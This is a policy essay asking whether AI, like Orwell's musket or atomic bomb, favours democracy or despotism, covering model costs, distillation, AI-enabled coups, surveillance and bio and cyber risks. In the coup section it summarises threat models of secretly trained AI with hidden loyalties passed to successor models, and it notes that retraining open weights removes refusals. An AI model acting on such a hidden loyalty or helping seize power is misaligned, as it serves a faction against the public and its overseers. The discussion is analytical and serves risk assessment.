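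Stanley's second test is what people can run on their own machines. At the end of 2025, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. The largest open-weight models do not fit on such a card. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters. It uses only about 37 billion at a time, which saves computation, but the machine still has to hold all of them in memory. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, about twenty times what the best consumer card holds. Most households can't afford that hardware, though a university or a small government can.

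Many people who could run a model at home won't bother. *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* (Stanley, 2025) quotes Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging service Signal, as saying that "people don't want to run their own servers". Most people use Gmail, for example, even though anyone can set up an email server. By Orwell's test, AI is closer to the musket than it was in 2022, but mainly for people who make the effort to run a model themselves.

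### Catching up

Keeping close behind the leading AI companies costs far less than leading. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, and Chinese companies own about a twentieth of the world's AI computing power. Yet the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, are only months behind the best models on sale.

A rough calculation makes this less surprising. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If so, each equal step in intelligence requires multiplying resources by the same factor. Suppose a rival always has a tenth of the leader's resources, and both quadruple their resources every year. The rival then reaches the leader's present level in about 20 months, because that is how long resources take to grow tenfold at that rate.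 Anything the rival learns from the leader shortens the delay.

A follower can learn a good deal from the leading AI developers. Researchers publish their methods and change employers often, and Stanley doubts that any company could keep a breakthrough to itself for long. The later nuclear states similarly benefited from knowing that a bomb was possible. But followers still have to do their own research. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that the final training run used only a small share of research computing at all three. The rest went to experiments and other development work.

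Followers can also use distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. Stanley's example is the unfinished sentence "That movie was really". A large model must be trained on an enormous amount of text to learn that the next word is "amazing" 30 percent of the time and "terrible" 28 percent. A smaller model can learn those percentages directly from the large one, with much less work. A distilled version of Google's BERT, an early language model, is 7.5 times smaller than the original and performs more than 96 percent as well.

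A company that distils a rival's closed model usually sees only the finished answers, not the full list of percentages, so it learns less from each one, but it can ask millions of questions. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the Chinese progress came from distillation, because DeepSeek also made and published real advances in efficiency.

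Distillation works only on models that a rival can query, and laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. During those seven months, comparisons of public models would have underestimated OpenAI's lead. Such comparisons still leave out unreleased models, so the open models' measured lag of some months is a minimum. The open models are doing well on Stanley's third test, but they depend partly on what the leading laboratories choose to sell.

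### The best model or a good enough one

Whether AI is expensive in Orwell's sense depends on which model counts as the dominant weapon. The musket counted as dominant in Orwell's essay because it was good enough, not because it was the most powerful weapon of its day.

Citizens also do not need the best model for much of what they might want from AI. One of Stanley's examples is a reporter who needs to search a million pages of government accounts. Once an open-weight model can read accounts reliably, the reporter does not need a better one, and the price soon falls to almost nothing.

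Other uses set one AI system against another. If an attacker's model finds flaws in a program that the defender's model misses, a lead of a few months may be decisive. The low price of the weaker model then does little to help the defender, just as Orwell's simple weapons gave "claws" to the weak only while the strong had no answer to them. MacKenzie suggests that AI companies keep spending despite diminishing returns partly because many people believe that even a slightly better model will win most of the market. Even if that belief is wrong, it explains why the companies do not settle for last year's model at a thirteenth of the price.

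The number of agents matters as well as their quality. According to Epoch AI, the chips due to ship through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents if they used efficient open models. Cheap models would let ordinary people have a few agents each, but whoever owned the data centres could run millions. Falling prices do not remove that advantage, because the largest buyers pay less too. Tabarrok adds that AI companies' newest models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance, so open models threaten the companies less than it seems.

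AI in 2026 is already close to Orwell's cheap rifle for work that only has to meet a fixed standard. It is closer to his expensive atomic bomb when AI systems compete with each other, and the cost of keeping up with the best systems is still rising.

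## Whether control of costly AI would bring despotism

Even if the best AI stays so expensive that only a handful of organisations can ever build it, that alone would not bring despotism. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners, and a newcomer would need tens of billions of dollars to compete with them, but neither company governs anyone. Anyone who applies Orwell's rule to AI must explain why owning such expensive AI would give its owner power over other people.

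In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes how AI could lead to despotism in a worst case. A few AI companies could dominate the economy and turn their wealth into political power. Elites could stop needing everyone else's labour and military service, and people could stop learning skills that machines had made worthless. Carvalho points out that only the dominance of a few companies depends on AI being hard for competitors to match. Elites no longer needing other people is the most direct route to despotism, and it could happen even if AI were cheap.

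### Power and cooperation

A dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to disperse crowds, collect taxes and run power stations, and they can refuse. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, a general strike shut the city down, and he gave up after four days. The Moscow coup of 1991 failed partly for the same reason. Most of the time nobody has to refuse, because a ruler who expects a refusal does not give the order or makes concessions first.

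AI removes this check if it obeys whoever controls it and can do the work of people who might refuse. The ruler can then replace anyone who refuses, and has less reason to offer the rest anything.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025. They describe three ways a small group could seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of government could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and the army might later adopt it without noticing its hidden loyalty. The model could also pass that loyalty on when it helped to train its successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves, which would let them plan, hack and design weapons better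 than anyone else.

The secret loyalty has no parallel in Orwell's essay, since a factory cannot make tanks that later turn on the army that bought them. A secret loyalty also doesn't require an especially expensive model, only one that the government trusts.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that today's autocracies can be only as inhumane as the people carrying out their orders are willing to be. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could run an army of drones without anyone else's help. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger and democracies with advanced AI second, because a government whose tools need so few operators could get round the safeguards against using an army at home.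 He ranks AI companies fourth and calls it "somewhat awkward" to include them. Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, so it has a commercial interest in his advice to arm democracies with AI, but that interest does not explain why he includes his own industry among the dangers.

Rulers have also needed people for information. Mathias Risse, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, draws on the work of David Stasavage, who found in his history of democracy that early democracies arose where rulers could not tell what their subjects owned or produced. These rulers had to consult their subjects because they could not tax them without cooperation and because people could leave. Longer-lasting autocracies relied on a strong bureaucracy instead of consent. An AI system that reads accounts and messages would give a ruler the same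 knowledge with far fewer bureaucrats.

Carvalho uses Japan's samurai as an example of what happens to people whose service a state no longer needs. They were superb swordsmen, but in the nineteenth century they were no match for conscripted peasants with rifles, and they soon lost their place in society. By Orwell's rule this was a democratic change, because a simpler weapon let ordinary men replace an elite. AI could in turn replace the conscripts, who could then lose their place in society as the samurai did.

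The argument assumes that AI can do enough of the physical work. Drones can attack a crowd, but somebody has to maintain them, repair the power lines and guard the data centre. Amodei says that the drones in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous. But a ruler who depends on a thousand technicians is much less constrained than one who depends on a million soldiers, and may be able to easily pay the technicians well and watch them closely.

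It also assumes that the AI will obey. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, and to let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, also published in January 2026, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures of power have always needed. Models that refused to help would then limit power as uncooperative people have in the past. But anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1, and so could remove the refusal.

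### The number of people and the price

AI could reduce the number of people a ruler needs whether it is expensive or cheap. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, used about 91,000 full-time staff and nearly 190,000 informers to watch 16 million people. Suppose that the same number of people today each write or say 5,000 words a day where a device can record them, and that a small open-weight model can read a million words for ten cents. Reading all 80 billion words would cost $8,000 a day, or about $3 million a year. Even at ten times that price, almost any government could afford it.

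The model would make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one person in a hundred, it would add 160,000 people to the list of suspects. The government would still need police to make the arrests, but it would no longer need most of the informers and clerks, some of whom might have kept quiet about a neighbour.

Governments can already do some of this without frontier models. Barez, Friend and colleagues argue in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025) that city-wide face recognition, automatic removal of social media posts and software that predicts crime already strengthen authoritarian rule. They note that these systems make decisions without human involvement. They say that researchers have hardly measured how widely governments use technical safeguards such as privacy protection, so it is hard to tell how much those safeguards help.

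Expensive AI could leave more people able to refuse to help a would-be despot. A frontier data centre needs builders, engineers, and suppliers of chips and large amounts of electricity, any of whom could in principle do so. The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent, however, because most of the people who worked on it did not know what it was. The builders also lose their leverage once the data centre is running.

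The price of AI matters more for resistance. Amodei expects that only comparably powerful AI could stop hostile drones or hackers, and that a population without it could not defend itself. If such AI stays expensive, the government will have it and the public won't. Even if it becomes cheap, the public may get some, but the government can still buy far more, and a citizen's AI model is not much help against a drone. Cheap AI would therefore weaken despotism only if people could use it to resist, organise or hide.

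### A lead over other states

A state or company that leads in AI does not automatically have anything like a nuclear monopoly. Even when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, from 1945 to 1949, it did not stop the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments on Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin.

A lead in AI would resemble that monopoly only if it gave its owner a way of winning that a rival could not counter, and if the owner could build and deploy it before the rival caught up. Open-weight models lag the leading models by only months, and six months is little time to design a new kind of drone, build a factory and produce a fleet.

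Amodei thinks the lead could grow, because each generation of AI can help build the next. If the leader's research went ten times as fast as the rival's, six months would bring five years of progress at the rival's pace. He compares a conflict between such unequal powers to "a war between humans and mice". But the lead would grow this much only if the leader alone got the speed-up. A rival six months behind would soon have AI that sped up its research too, unless the leader could cut off the rival's supply of chips or keep its own methods secret.

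The leader would also have to overcome other states' nuclear weapons. Amodei suggests that powerful AI might find hidden submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, without creating an obvious moment for a nuclear response. He concedes that all of this may be infeasible. Blinding some satellites would not be enough, since a country that kept even a few missiles could destroy the attacker's largest cities.

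A lead could give a state economic power more easily. Carvalho imagines other countries depending on American AI for much of their intellectual work, so that withdrawing it would resemble a national strike. The supplier could also quietly make the service worse for a customer it disliked, and the customer would struggle to prove it. The next best model available limits this power. A threat to cut a country off would have little effect if the country could switch to an open-weight model that is nearly as good, but the threat would be more serious if it lacked the data centres to run the replacement.

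A balance between the leading states would prevent a single world government but would not protect their own people. Amodei warns that several powers, none able to conquer the others, could each repress its own population, "as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*". The rulers in Orwell's novel become absolute because no foreign enemy can punish their mistakes, whereas those in Amodei's scenario are secure because their subjects have no powerful AI. Unequal access to AI is a better explanation for domestic repression than the bomb was.

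### Customers, companies and courts

The most obvious difference between AI and the bomb is that the public uses AI. More than a billion people write letters, check symptoms and do homework with it, whereas ordinary people had no use for nuclear weapons. AI companies also make money by giving people access to their product, so they have a financial reason to spread it, which the Manhattan Project did not have.

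Even if many people use AI, a few companies could still control it. Stanley worries that if everyone relied on a few companies' models, those companies could filter what people learn through biases too subtle to detect. They could also collect their users' most private questions, or shut out people the government disliked. Amodei likewise fears that a company could use its products to indoctrinate its customers. Competition helps because people can leave a service they distrust, but they first have to notice that something is wrong.

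The companies that own most frontier AI must also obey the law, and they have no army or police. Amodei ranks them below states as a risk partly because much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or "exceedingly suspicious".

That reassurance depends on the government. Henry Ford's company switched from making cars to making bombers during the Second World War, and Carvalho expects governments to get similarly involved in the AI industry long before any war. Carvalho expects them to finance it, protect it from spies and perhaps choose which companies survive, until it merges with the security services. Amodei adds that undemocratic governments could seize the large data centres that foreign companies have built on their territory. They would then have enough computing power to run frontier AI, though not the expertise to improve it.

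Courts can sometimes stop a seizure. In April 1952 President Truman took over most of America's steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court made him give it back. A company in a dictatorship has no such protection, so private ownership helps most in countries where rulers already obey judges. Even there, it would not stop a government from buying AI instead of seizing it.

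### What institutions can change

Besides the photocopier, Stanley discusses broadcast television, which suits a despot because one station can broadcast to millions who cannot reply. Democracies limited the danger with independent control, free speech rights and rules protecting competition and diversity. The same technology served the Communist Party in Moscow, so it did not determine the result.

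*Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, by the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980), distinguishes technologies that require certain social arrangements from those that are merely strongly compatible with them. Solar power is compatible with local control, but a central authority could run it too. Winner thought the atomic bomb was so lethal that it required a strict chain of command under any government: "The internal social system of the bomb must be authoritarian". This claim covers only the organisation that controls the bomb. He thought that democracies had to stop that organisation's habits from spreading to the rest of society, which implies that they could.

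Risse applies Winner's distinction to AI and compares it to roads, which can connect people to work or cut them off from it depending on where planners put them. The comparison seems right for most uses of AI. Training a frontier model requires a large organisation with managers, as running an airline does, but people can use the model without living under a dictatorship. A fully automated army is closer to the bomb, because someone must be able to command and stop it. Even then, a law could require several people from different branches of government to approve an order, and Amodei suggests oversight from outside the executive.

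*All Watched Over*, a July 2026 post on the blog Windows On Theory, argues hopefully that legislators and the public can still decide who controls AI. It points out that computers in the 1960s were huge, expensive and closely associated with the military, until Californian hobbyists helped to create the personal computer. The post acknowledges that AI is instead moving into ever larger data centres. The history of computers supports Orwell's argument more than the post's, since computers reached ordinary people by becoming small and cheap. It doesn't show whether laws could spread power over machines that stay large.

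Winner's warning about plutonium may fit AI better than his remarks on the bomb. He argued that if power stations ran on plutonium, terrorists might steal some, and the government would use that danger to justify wiretaps, informers and background checks. Fear of losing control of the technology would make repression seem reasonable, even though the technology would not directly require it. A stolen AI model is easier to move than plutonium, because a thief only has to copy a file.

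### Cheap AI and barbarism

Orwell also feared that a cheap bomb might have plunged the world into barbarism, and that fear gives people a reason to want some concentration of power. Amodei fears despotism, but he also fears that AI will let an unskilled person carry out a biological attack that once required years of training. By mid-2025 Anthropic's tests suggested that AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in some relevant areas. Amodei thinks the best objection is that few people want to carry out such an attack and that those who do are rarely patient enough, but he considers that a flimsy protection.

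The number of people with access matters even if almost all of them are harmless. Suppose two governments have a weapon, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one uses it that year is about 0.2 percent. If a million people have it instead, each with only a one-in-a-million chance of using it, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. Deterrence also works poorly against a million people, because some of them want to die or expect to stay hidden.

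The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* concludes that governments should monopolise the most dangerous AI before it becomes cheap. It predicts that the United States and China will do this together, as they might restrict nuclear weapons, and will let the public use safer versions. It also suggests that even if a handful of people ended up in charge, AI would make it so cheap to keep everyone comfortable that a few mildly generous rulers could do it.

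One commenter replied that powerful people also enjoy dominating others, and that comfort without power would not last. The commenter argued that ordinary people gained political rights when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and that cheap offensive weapons would protect those rights now. In North Korea, by contrast, the rulers can threaten other countries, but the people have no means of threatening their rulers.

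The reply is convincing about generous rulers but much less so about weapons. A peasant could aim a musket at a knight, but a pathogen would also infect other peasants, and the knight might get better medical care. Such a weapon lets its owner cause a disaster but gives the public little bargaining power. The history of voting rights also counts against the commenter's argument, since rulers seem to have conceded more to men they needed than to men they feared.

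*All Watched Over* is more cautious. Its author works on AI safety and accepts that the dangers are real, but notes that governments have long used real threats to take away freedoms. There were Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency did pursue real terrorists, but the post argues that the loss of liberty was not worth it. It therefore calls for evidence of the danger and evidence that a given restriction works.

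Some restrictions don't concentrate much power. Anthropic runs a filter that blocks answers about biological weapons, which accounts for nearly 5 percent of the cost of running some models. Amodei also wants companies that make DNA to screen their orders, which would help no matter which AI a customer had used. Neither measure requires a government to own every capable model. But a company cannot enforce a filter on an open-weight model that someone runs at home, so the argument for central control is strongest for those models.

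Cyberattacks offer some current evidence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Alexander Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) says the agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software, used with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. One would expect such a rise if a dangerous tool became cheap. But the attackers exploited old weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

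Defenders have the same technology. Earlier that month the agency's head, Richard Horne, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The developers of Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. The NCSC had already judged that capable open models probably make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence. Keeping those models from the public would therefore also keep them from many of the people who repair software.

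So far the rise in attacks is a serious nuisance but far from barbarism, and it gives little support to a monopoly on AI. It is less useful for judging the risk from biology. Amodei thinks defenders have some hope of keeping up with hackers, whereas a disease spreads by itself while governments organise vaccinations. That difference could justify tighter limits on AI help with biological weapons, but it would not justify giving the same few people sole control of surveillance systems and armed drones.
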